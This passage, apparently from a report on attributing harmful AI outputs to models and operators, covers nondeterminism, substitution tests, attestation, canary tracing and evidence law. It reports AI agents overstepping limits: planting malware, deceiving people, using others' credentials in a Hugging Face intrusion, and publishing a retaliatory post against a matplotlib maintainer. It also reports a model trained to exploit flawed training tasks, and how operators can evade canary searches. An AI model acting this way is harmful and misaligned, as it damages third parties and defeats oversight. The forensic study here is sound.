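The agreements would not help the accountant whom the lender's assistant called a fraudster. They give injured people no right to ask for a search, and the evaluators mainly study how models behave in training, tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can report incidents, but no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their access and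 independence.

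## Whether the model tested later is the one that caused the harm

Even an accurate log only names the version that wrote a harmful reply. To find out why it did so, or to check the log, an investigator will usually want to test the model. The simplest test is a replay, which means sending the same input again to see whether the same output comes back. Engineers debug ordinary software this way, and a court might expect it to work for AI too. But if the accountant's lawyer typed the customer's question into the lender's assistant a month later, the answer could easily be harmless, for any of these reasons:

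| What differs | How it changes the answer | What someone must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Software picks each token partly by chance | The random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) and the settings |
| Rounding | Tiny errors in the arithmetic depend on what else the server is doing | Nothing helps unless the provider had already made its arithmetic repeatable |
| Instructions | The lender has rewritten them | A dated copy |
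| Retrieved documents | Someone has removed the news report that misled the assistant | A copy of what the software retrieved |
| Router | It sends the question to another model | The router's log |
| Silent update | The provider has replaced the version | The old version's weights |

The lender could restore its own instructions and documents if it had kept copies, but it could not restore the provider's old version of the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a silent update can defeat even an outside investigator who has saved the transcripts, the times and the API version. A later test also needs the same safeguards as the original system. OpenAI, for example, had reduced those on GPT-5.6 Sol before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

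### Rounding errors and other customers' requests

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The probabilities therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server was. This rarely matters, but when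 two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and everything after that token may change too.

An AI company gave Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company changed the software so that the batch of requests processed together no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 answers were identical.

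Wording differs more often than substance does. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on a server running SGLang, a popular program for serving models, and the final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). However, chatbots usually run at a temperature above zero, and the resulting random sampling adds much more variation than rounding does.

An investigator can't avoid the problem by testing at a quiet time. Servers often save their calculations for a piece of text and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone and still found that this reuse could change the answer. Every chat with the lender's assistant starts with the same hidden instructions, so its provider may well save and reuse the calculations for them.

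### What repeatable serving now costs

A provider can make replays work by fixing both the random draws and the rounding differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a saved seed makes the draws repeatable, while the rounding differences need separate changes to the serving software. SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, both have optional modes for this. The modes are slow, and Xin and colleagues measured between 1.67 and 10.3 times the normal time per token. *Vosti* (2026) found that both modes still produced slightly different numbers when it varied batch sizes and the reuse of saved calculations.

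Detent, the method that Xin and colleagues developed, takes only 4 to 17 percent longer than normal. It keeps the fast calculations but fixes in advance the few choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. When the researchers used saved seeds to re-run randomly sampled outputs from a 70-billion-parameter model in different batches, the outputs were identical to the last bit. If a request breaks one of the method's conditions, the server stops with an error instead of switching to a different calculation, and that would be useful in evidence.

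Repeatable serving can reproduce an answer only with the same model, hardware, software version and settings, so the provider has to record all of them. The provider also has to be using it when the harm occurs. If the provider switches to it afterwards, it will get a consistent answer to the customer's question, but not necessarily the one she got.

### Three answers in *Matter of Weber*

A New York judge ran a small replay experiment in *Matter of Weber*, an October 2024 decision published by New York Courts. A trust beneficiary claimed that the trustee should have sold a property in the Bahamas years earlier. The beneficiary's damages expert had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, but could not remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot reached its answers.

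Judge Jonathan Schopf of the Saratoga County Surrogate's Court, which deals with wills and trusts, therefore used a court computer to ask Copilot himself what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. The answer was $949,070.97. The same question produced $948,209.63 on a second computer and a little more than $951,000 on a third.

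The sums differ by only about 0.3%, but Schopf wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" called Copilot's reliability into question. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should first hold a *Frye* hearing, which in New York tests whether experts in the field generally accept a method. None of this decided the case, because he had already rejected the expert's figures for other reasons. The expert had calculated losses from 2004, although the trust did not own the property until 2008, and had ignored the $485,000 from its sale in 2022.

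The experiment could not show why the sums differed. The cause may have been random sampling, but Copilot may also have found different web pages, or one of the computers may have used a different version of it. Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and took its cautious replies as a sign that its developers knew it needed supervision. The replies are weak evidence of what the developers knew, for the same reason that a chatbot's answer about its own name is weak evidence of which model it is.

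Variation matters differently in a suit over a harmful output than in an expert's calculation. A calculation is less useful if its result changes from one computer to the next, but a false accusation that appears in one reply out of 20 still harms the accountant. If the lender asked the question again and got a harmless answer, that would be very little evidence that the customer had faked her screenshot.

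Read literally, Schopf's rule would require a hearing on the harmful reply itself, because an AI system generated it. A court would probably limit the rule to AI output that a party offers as correct, such as an expert's calculation.

### Testing whether a service runs the model it claims

Before drawing conclusions from a later test, an investigator should check that the service is running the model it names. Because individual answers vary, researchers compare many of the service's answers with those of the genuine model, then calculate how likely the difference would be to arise by chance.

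*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a service is running a particular open-weight model, using a trusted copy that the auditor runs locally. For each question, the auditor collects one answer from the service and many from the trusted copy, scores them all by how predictable their words are to the trusted copy, and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the service runs the same model, the ranks should be evenly spread, with about a tenth of the answers in each tenth of the ranking. Too many at one end indicates a difference between the service and the trusted copy. A statistical test then gives the p-value, which is how often a service running the genuine model would produce ranks at least that uneven. Zhu and colleagues report a difference when the p-value is below 5%.

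If an auditor applied the 5% threshold to 100 honest services, about five would fail. A p-value of 3% does not mean the service has a 3% chance of being honest.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that doesn't need the model's weights. The auditor asks about facts obscure enough that different models give different answers, but not so obscure that the genuine model's answers vary. The genuine model's answers can be wrong, as long as they are consistent. The auditor first measures how often the official service's answers differ from its own earlier ones, then counts how often the suspect service's answers differ from the official ones. If the official service's answers change at most 10% of the time, a service running the genuine model would produce 20 or more mismatches on 100 questions no more than about once in 500 tests.

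Fang and colleagues detected all 155 substitutions that would make commercial sense, such as a cheaper model in place of an expensive one. They had no false alarms in 46 trials with genuine models, 30 of which used altered settings. In a field study of 28 endpoints on six platforms, seven were inconsistent with the advertised model. At a 5% threshold, one or two false alarms would be normal if all 28 endpoints ran the models they advertised, so chance is unlikely to explain all seven. The test can't determine whether the cause was another model or an unusual configuration.

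Partial substitution is harder to find. The *API-TAIL* test usually detects it when it affects 10% of requests, and needs 200 responses, less than $0.16 in API charges and a few minutes of computing. It allows for differences in settings between honest providers, and its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints. But it detected essentially none of the 10% substitutions, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was an older release of the same model, served by the model's developer with ordinary user settings. With 200 requests, it missed 93% of cases in which the older release wrote a quarter of the answers. It did much better against another company's copy of the same older release, so its accuracy depends on how a company runs the substitute as well as on which version it is.

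A substitution can also mislead anyone who later tests the genuine model. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of 24 resold endpoints failed a fingerprint test and three more showed large deviations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through three resellers. If a customer of one of those resellers received a dangerous dosage recommendation, tests of Google's service could make the error look far less likely than it was.

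Passing a fingerprint test is not conclusive either. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that a provider can train a cheap model to imitate an expensive one's fingerprint.

The tests also cover a service only as it is on the day of testing, so an endpoint that passes in October may have been running something else in July. A lender could reduce this problem by testing its supplier regularly and keeping the dated results. Fang and colleagues put the cost for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about $0.67 per test after the initial set-up, so weekly tests would cost about $35 a year.

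### What repeated runs can show

If a version makes a false accusation in one of every 20 replies, a single replay will miss it 95% of the time. A hundred replays will miss it less than 1% of the time and also show roughly how often it happens.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) studied its models' attacks on real systems during tests, including the one in which Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package. Anthropic repeatedly ran models on simulated versions of such tasks, with another AI system playing the outside world, and counted the runs in which a model took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of its 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of theirs.

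The 82% is good evidence that the original incident was not a fluke. The version also matters, since an investigator who tested only Mythos 5.1 would have seen harmful actions less than half as often.

Such rates would be much weaker evidence of which model was responsible if the logs had been lost. Suppose the only suspects were Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and they were equally likely at the start. If the simulated rates applied to the real incident, the probability that Mythos 5 did it would be 82 / (82 + 33), or about 71%. If all eight models Anthropic tested were equally likely at the start, the probability for Mythos 5 would be only 31%. That is too low for a civil claim, even though Mythos 5 would be more than twice as likely as any other model.

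The simulated rates may not apply to the real incident, either. Anthropic warns that they are probably too high, because the AI system running the simulation was trying to draw out harmful behaviour. In all the harmful runs, the model's written reasoning treated the simulated situation as fake in some way. The UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos 5 with real internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The two tests counted different things, but the gap is a reason not to apply a rate from one set-up to another.

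Small changes in training can matter just as much. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face intrusion, the standard Claude Opus 4.8 never attacked, but a variant that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its training tasks attacked in 38% of runs.

Anthropic also restarted models from points in the original transcripts, which preserves more of the real situation. In one incident, an unreleased research model had stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real. When restarted from that point, the research model stopped about 5.5% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 stopped about 14% of the time. The logs show that the research model was the source, although these rates alone would make Mythos 5.1 seem more likely. So a low rate in later runs is not a good reason to rule out a model that a reliable log identifies.

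Repeated runs are more useful for finding causes, because investigators can change one thing at a time. When Anthropic added a line to the Mythos 5 transcript that clearly stated a machine was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the harmful package by its original route. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. Weaker hints that the internet was real made no clear difference.

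Someone with the lender's saved instructions and documents could do the same by asking the customer's question 200 times with the news report about the other man and 200 times without it. If the accusation appeared 60 times with the report and never without it, the report very probably contributed to the false answer.

### Proving which version wrote a reply

With version attestation, investigators wouldn't have to infer the version from behaviour. Most of the parts exist, though Dehghantanha and Homayoun list it as an open problem. Before putting a version into service, a provider could compute a hash of its weights, software and settings and give it to an outsider. Each reply could then come with a signed receipt containing that hash, the time, the random seed, and hashes of the full input and the reply. Signing takes well under a millisecond. If the customer keeps the receipt, the provider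 can't later change its account of which version answered. But the receipt could be false from the start, so someone needs a way to check it.

An examiner who has the model's weights can test whether it wrote a recorded reply by feeding the reply back in and checking, at each token, whether the model would have chosen that token with the recorded seed. Because the model isn't writing the reply again, a rounding difference affects one token without changing everything after it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's API, differences occurred at only a few positions in the text. This gives some reason to think the method works on commercial services.

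The examiner still has to decide how much difference to tolerate. With ordinary serving software, Xin and colleagues could reproduce the exact probabilities for only 1% to 48% of tokens, depending on the set-up. An examiner who allows for this might also accept a slightly altered version of the model. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported that a check that tolerates small differences could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a compressed copy, but it needed about 300 tokens, and the assistant's reply about the accountant was shorter than that. With Detent, Xin and colleagues reproduced every probability exactly, so under the same conditions even one mismatch would show that something was different.

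Recomputation also requires the provider to keep retired versions of the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which costs around $40 a month to store.

Secure hardware can provide evidence of which model is running at the time of the reply. The processor computes a hash of the software it loads and signs a report containing the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. That software can then check the model's weights. In a 2024 benchmark by Jianwei Zhu and colleagues, Nvidia's version slowed most requests by less than 7%. But the provider usually has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail that lets someone with such access and less than $1,000 of equipment extract secret keys and forge reports.

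A cryptographic proof lets anyone check that a model with a particular hash produced a particular output, without seeing the weights or trusting the provider or the chip. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. That is too slow to do for every chat but might be acceptable for a single disputed reply. These proofs also generally replace the original arithmetic with a whole-number approximation, so where two tokens were almost equally probable, the proof might support a different word from the one the customer saw.

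## Whether an account or a device identifies the operator

A signed receipt can prove which version of a model produced a reply, but not who was using the model. To find the operator, an investigator has to trace the output to a session (one continuous exchange with a model), then to an account, a device, and a person, who may have been working for a firm. A different company often holds the records for each step.

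| Step | Records that can connect the two | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Output to session | The provider's request log | The log is gone, or nobody knows which provider to ask |
| Session to account | The login or access key that came with the request | Someone stole the key, or the account belongs to a reseller |
| Account to device | Network addresses and sign-in times | Many people share the network, or the machine is rented or hijacked |
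| Device to person | User profiles, witnesses, other activity at the same time | Several people share a login, or an agent was working unattended |
| Person to firm | Contracts, invoices, work instructions | An employee was acting for himself |

In the lender's case, the operator is a firm, and nobody at the firm typed the false sentence about the accountant.

### Stolen and shared credentials

Software usually signs in to a provider with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can send requests that the provider records under the owner's account and bills to the owner. An owner who claims theft can often support the claim with the provider's records, which may show requests from unfamiliar network addresses or in unusual numbers. But an owner can also claim theft falsely to avoid responsibility, so investigators need to check those records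 before accepting the claim.

Agents can use other people's credentials too, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face incident. They can also do this without a break-in. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent on an engineer's work laptop that needed information about an Amazon cloud system and used the engineer's credentials because the engineer was already signed in. The article promotes a security product and is poor evidence of how often this happens. But if an agent did damage this way, Amazon's log could show the engineer's identity for commands the engineer never typed.

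An account's name is even weaker evidence. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, reports that OpenAI agents using an old German-language wiki as a message board created an account whose name looked like an administrator's, but with a Cyrillic character that looks almost exactly like a Latin "e". Someone working from a screenshot would probably have blamed the administrator.

American courts have faced a similar problem with internet connections. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company sued the subscriber of a connection that someone had used to share its film illegally. He ran an adult care home where residents and visitors could go online. The appeals court held that being the subscriber was not enough by itself to support the claim. A court could reason the same way about an AI account that ten employees share.

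Agents that start other agents add steps between the account and the operator. If they all use one key, the provider can find the account but may not be able to tell which agent gave the harmful instruction. If they belong to different companies, the account may lead to the wrong company. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent asks a research company's agent to collect prices, and the second agent overwhelms a competitor's website. The provider's log for the second agent would lead to the research company. To discover the shop's part, investigators would need a record of who set the task.

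### The cloned voice at Pikesville High School

Police in Maryland traced a fake recording to a suspect mainly through ordinary records. *'Life will never be the same'* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports that the clip began to spread online on 17 January 2024. In it, Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Police suspected Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director. According to The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper, police said his motive was that Eiswert had started an investigation into improper payments Darien had made to a coach, who was also his roommate.

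The most useful evidence was an email account. Jmore's *Former Pikesville High Employee Arrested for Trying to Frame Principal* (2024) reports that an address linked to Darien had sent the recording to various people. At least three teachers received it, and one told police that she had forwarded it to a student, knowing it would spread quickly. According to Caplin News, police connected the sending account to the home of Darien's grandmother in Los Angeles. This is good evidence of who sent the recording, but the sender may not have made it.

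Police also had records from the school system's network. According to Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI* (2024), Darien had allegedly used it to reach OpenAI's tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Neither company then offered the public a way to clone a particular person's voice, so the records show that he was interested in AI, as many people were that winter, but not that he made the clip.

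Two audio experts examined the recording for the police. An analyst at the University of Colorado Denver found traces of AI-generated material and signs that a person had added background noise afterwards. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that someone had spliced several recordings together with unknown software. Their findings helped clear Eiswert but did not identify the program or its user. The case against Darien depended on the email account, the network records and the motive taken together, much as a court can authenticate an unsigned letter from its contents and circumstances.

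Police arrested Darien in April 2024, more than three months after the clip appeared. He had at first denied involvement. A year later, he entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts a conviction without admitting guilt, to one misdemeanour, disturbing school operations. Newsday reports that the judge sentenced him to four months in jail. Prosecutors had wanted six months, and they dropped the charges of theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness, according to KTVZ. The judge gave him some credit for an apology, but his plea was not a confession, so the identification rested on evidence that no jury heard.

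Eiswert also sued Darien and the school system. The parties later settled, but the court records do not give the terms. In a separate case, a federal court sentenced Darien in November 2026 for sexually exploiting a child (Segelbaum, 2026, *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced*).

### A signal for the agent to read

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) accepts that ordinary investigation is good enough for a single incident like this one, but argues that it can't handle large numbers of incidents, because each needs its own experts, permissions and requests to other companies. The paper compares this with the cataloguing of software flaws. The US standards agency NIST processed nearly 42,000 reported flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and its backlog still grew. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many AI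 incidents investigators will have to trace.

Their proposal is a faster way to find the account:

1. An authorised party, such as the police or a website's abuse team, puts a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read.
2. The authorised party notes when the agent read it.
3. It sends the signal and a short time window to each provider that might be running the agent's model.
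4. The provider searches the inputs it logged in that window and finds the matching session and account. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or hand over the customer's details if the law requires it.

The provider does not have to reveal anyone else's chats or know what the agent did in the outside world, which its logs usually do not record.

The simplest canary is a random reference number in a message or on a web page. In the tests, an exact search found every such number that had reached the model. Some did not reach it, because agents often shorten a page before the model reads it. Even when another language model shortened the page, the best-placed visible strings reached the model more than 60% of the time.

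Any text that is long enough and unique within the window can also serve as the signal, even if nobody planted it. This could help after a harmful chat has ended. In the lender's case, the signal could be the customer's question, which named the accountant.

An exact search fails if the operator's software rewrites incoming text, so for this case Chocron and colleagues instead use traits of the content, such as a caller's mood, the subject of a conversation or the layout of a page. The authorised party secretly picks a few traits from a longer list and works them into what the agent reads. The provider then uses a classifier to look for sessions with enough of those traits. The list for conversations had 30 traits, which allows 142,506 different sets of five. In the main comparison, the investigators picked five traits, and the provider required at least three of them in a conversation or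 four in the other settings.

| What the agent read | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found after general rewriting | Found after rewriting aimed at the listed traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Websites in hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

General rewriting has a fairly small effect on detection, but an operator who knows the list of traits can defeat most searches of conversations at this setting. Using nine traits instead of five raised detection under the same attack to 84.7%. The rewriting also removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages, so evading the search this way may make the operator's agent less effective.

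Even a low false-match rate can produce many false matches. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active in the window, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 innocent matches. Using nine traits and requiring six of them lowers the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent matches, but the search then finds only 79% of marked conversations. A match at that setting is enough to justify examining an account but not enough to accuse its owner.

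If the agent is still talking, the investigators can repeat the search with new traits. If the errors in the two searches were independent, the average number of innocent matches would fall from 20 to 0.04, and the right session would match both times about 62% of the time. The errors probably aren't fully independent, because a conversation that happens to show many traits the first time may well do so again.

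Performance on real logs could also be quite different. The conversations were synthetic, and the false match rate for hacking exercises came from only 150 sessions. In the hacking exercises and the web tests, the marked texts were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

The protocol assumes an honest provider that searches properly and has kept records linking sessions to accounts. This assumption is reasonable when the operator is an ordinary customer, but much less so when the provider is itself the operator, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face intrusion.

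Chocron and colleagues also exclude models that run entirely on the operator's own machines. They argue that many serious cases remain, since criminals want capable models too. For example, a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against about 30 targets.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project requires a person to be involved in any new code and understand it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people use to run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) pointed out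 that no central company could shut such agents down.

GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code, publicly showed what the account had done but not who owned it. The Shamblog later reported that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't identify the operator or show whether a person had told the software to retaliate.

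The operator came forward six days after the post. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that they did so anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". They said they had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched it between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. They denied ordering the post or reading it before publication.

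This identification therefore came from an admission, and it was only partial. The statement appeared on the agent's blog, which is good evidence that its writer controlled the blog, but it did not reveal who the writer was. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still lists the operator and the model as unidentified. In an analysis the database reproduces, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent. He also warns that the operator's account may be invented.

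A lawsuit might have got further, because in the United States a claimant can often sue an unnamed person and subpoena a website for the email address and network addresses behind an account. If the addresses had led to a rented machine, the rental company might have had payment details.

The canary protocol might have worked too, because the agent read and answered comments on GitHub. Investigators would have had to ask every provider the operator might have used, since only one of them may have received a given comment. A canary in a public comment could also have matched the sessions of innocent people. Shambaugh, for example, was asking several chatbots to research the incident, so a search could have returned his account as well as the operator's.

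### Models on a private computer

If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider has a log to search. Investigators have to find the computer first, usually through whatever the person did with the output. For example, the evidence against Darien included the email account that sent the recording, and police could have traced that account even if he had made the recording on his own computer. If the operator leaves no such trail, a fingerprint test could at best identify the model.

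Investigators who have the computer may find a lot of evidence on it. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested three popular programs for running models locally: LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp. He installed each on clean Windows and Linux systems, entered ten scripted prompts, shut the system down normally and searched a copy of the disk.

LM Studio left the fullest record. Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and replies, along with the times, model names and settings. The program may also keep copies of documents the user gave the model, even after the user deletes the originals.

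In one examination of Ollama, the history file contained every prompt typed at the command line, but not the replies or the prompts that other software had sent to the model. A separate server log can show when the program loaded a model or received a request, but it may include the text of a request only if the user has turned on detailed logging.

When a llama.cpp user included the prompt in the command that started the program, the system's command history usually preserved it, but when the user typed it in an interactive chat, Murtuza recovered nothing from the disk. The prompt and reply may still be in the computer's memory, but they disappear when the program stops or the computer shuts down. Police who switch off a suspect's computer could therefore destroy the only copy.

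The model files can be better evidence of the version than what a hosted service offers. Ollama keeps a list of hashes that identify the exact files a user downloaded, and the file format that all three programs use records details such as the model's design and how much it was compressed. Investigators can run the same file again without worrying that a provider has replaced it. But finding a model shows only that someone could have used it, not that it wrote the harmful text.

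Murtuza tested versions from August 2025 and assumed that the suspect had not encrypted the disk or securely erased files. A real computer with months of use would be harder to examine. He also suggests that choosing llama.cpp over LM Studio may indicate technical skill and an awareness of how to avoid leaving evidence. The choice may indicate skill, but many developers use llama.cpp for ordinary work, so it is very weak evidence of an intention to hide anything.

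Even a complete chat history may not identify the person at the keyboard. Several people may use the same profile on a family computer, and LM Studio saves chats as ordinary text that someone could edit. Each chat's file name includes the time the chat began, so investigators can compare that time with browsing records, messages or witnesses' accounts of who was at home. LM Studio can also answer requests from other devices, so the person who used the model may not be the owner of the computer that ran it. Its server logs can record those devices' network addresses.

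## Whether courts should accept statistical identification of a model

If someone runs a model on their own computer and then destroys the disk, any harmful text it wrote may be the only evidence of its source. Suppose an anonymous website publishes a 900-word article that falsely accuses an accountant of fraud. He can't find the publisher, so he sues lab A, the developer he suspects. His expert has run a fingerprint test and wants to testify that one of A's models wrote the article. The judge has to decide whether the jury may hear that testimony.

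### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party calling an expert must show the court that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. A 2023 amendment wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule because, as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains, many courts had been treating these requirements as questions for the jury.

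Judges usually assess the reliability of expert testimony with factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. They ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it. The testimony must also fit the facts in dispute. In the Court's example, an expert on the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a night was dark, but not whether a full moon made somebody behave irrationally.

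Researchers can measure a fingerprint test's accuracy by running it on texts whose source they know and counting the mistakes, and the other side's expert can repeat the work. If the model version is still available, researchers can also generate thousands of new samples from it, whereas a handwriting expert can't get new samples from a suspect who has died.

The error rate depends on what the expert claims. Fable 5.2 almost always recognised texts from the three biggest labs but hardly ever identified the exact model when it was recent. Courts shouldn't let an expert cite the result for labs to support a claim about a specific version.

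There are few standards for statistically identifying a model, and nobody has settled how long the text must be, how high the score must be, or which models the expert must consider. The choice of candidate models can decide the result, so two honest experts could accuse different companies. For example, ATLAS attributed most of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude when Kimi was not on its list of candidates.

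Peer review is easier to show, at least for methods that researchers have published in full. It is harder to show for a company that sells a detector but keeps its method secret, for the reasons raised about DNA software in *Pickett*. Even for a published method, reviewers who accept a paper about choosing between eight known models have not approved using the method to identify an unknown source.

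Most researchers would probably agree that models leave statistical traces in their outputs. They agree much less on whether a single text can identify the model that wrote it, and Cebrian and colleagues doubt that even a large number of texts can do so reliably.

Fit is harder to establish when someone has edited the text. With eight candidates, the best classifier that Modarres and colleagues trained was right 81% of the time on original texts and 56% on disguised ones. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the other seven models, it would be about 30 times as likely to name a model when that model wrote the original text as when a particular rival did. For a disguised text, it would be only about nine times as likely. The figures for disguised texts apply to the researchers' method of disguise, which may differ from what the website's editor did.

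| What the expert wants to say | Weakest factor | A reasonable ruling |
|---|---|---|
| One of lab A's models wrote the article | Standards, because the result depends on the candidates the expert chose | Admit it if the text is long and the expert discloses the candidates and measured error rates |
| Lab A's March version wrote it | Error rate | Exclude it unless the expert has shown that the test can separate the March version from its neighbours |
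| One of lab A's models wrote it, and somebody then edited it | Fit | Admit it only if the expert has tested the method on texts edited in a similar way |

### Lessons from fingerprints and bullets

Courts accepted several kinds of forensic comparison for decades before anyone measured how often examiners were wrong. In 2009, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nuclear DNA analysis was the only forensic method rigorously shown to connect evidence to a particular source consistently and with a high degree of certainty.

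In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) described what a proper validation study requires. The samples must resemble those in real cases, the examiners must not know the right answers, and the people running the study should have no stake in the result. PCAST also wanted more than one group to find similar error rates. Years of experience and confident testimony cannot replace such studies.

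PCAST was particularly critical of studies of firearms examiners in which the gun that had fired each bullet was always among the candidates. Examiners made very few false matches in these studies, partly because they could work by elimination. The only suitably designed study PCAST found had about one false match in 66 comparisons. The eight-model classifier test has the same weakness as the studies PCAST criticized, since the true source was always among the candidates.

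A long list of candidates creates a different problem, because someone who compares an article with hundreds of models will find a close match whether or not the true source is among them. The FBI ran into this problem with fingerprints after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, when it searched a large database for a print found on a bag of detonators and wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The computer had found a very similar print among millions, and several examiners then agreed that it matched. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police identified another man.

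PCAST also insisted on accounting for the uncertainty in small studies. Fang and colleagues, who test whether a service runs the model it advertises, had no false positives in 46 trials. If the trials were independent, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 6.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). To show that the rate is below 1%, an expert would need about 300 trials with no false positives.

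Such a study would be fairly cheap to run for the accountant's article. A colleague of the expert could generate several hundred accusatory articles of about 900 words, using lab A's models, their main rivals and some models that are not on the expert's list. The colleague would edit the articles as a website might, and the expert would then classify them without knowing their sources. This would measure the error rate for the kind of text in dispute, but not for forgeries that imitate lab A's style.

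The Department of Justice rejected much of the PCAST report, and most courts still admit fingerprint and firearms comparisons, sometimes with limits on how much certainty the examiner may express. Lab A would be unlikely to win by arguing only that model identification falls short of PCAST's criteria. But this history is a good reason to demand the studies now, before judges start admitting the evidence because other judges have.

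### What a 98% test can prove

Suppose the expert's test names lab A for 98% of texts by A's models and 1% of texts by other models. The test names A for the accountant's article. This result is 98 times as probable if one of A's models wrote the article as if another model did, so the likelihood ratio is 98.

To work out the probability that A's model wrote it, the jury also needs to know how likely this was before the test. That starting figure is called the base rate. Here is what the test would do with 1,000 candidate texts:

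| Share that A wrote | A's texts that the test names as A's | Other texts that the test names as A's | Probability that A wrote a text named as A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1 | about 10 | 9% |
| 5% | 49 | 9.5 | 84% |
| 40% | 392 | 6 | 98% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 98 gives odds of 98 to 19, or a probability of about 84%.

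The test identifies A in 98% of the cases where A is the source. A witness who tells the jury that there is therefore a 98% chance that A wrote the article has confused this figure with the one the jury needs, which is how often A is the source when the test identifies A. At a base rate of 40%, the two figures happen to be about equal, which can hide the mistake.

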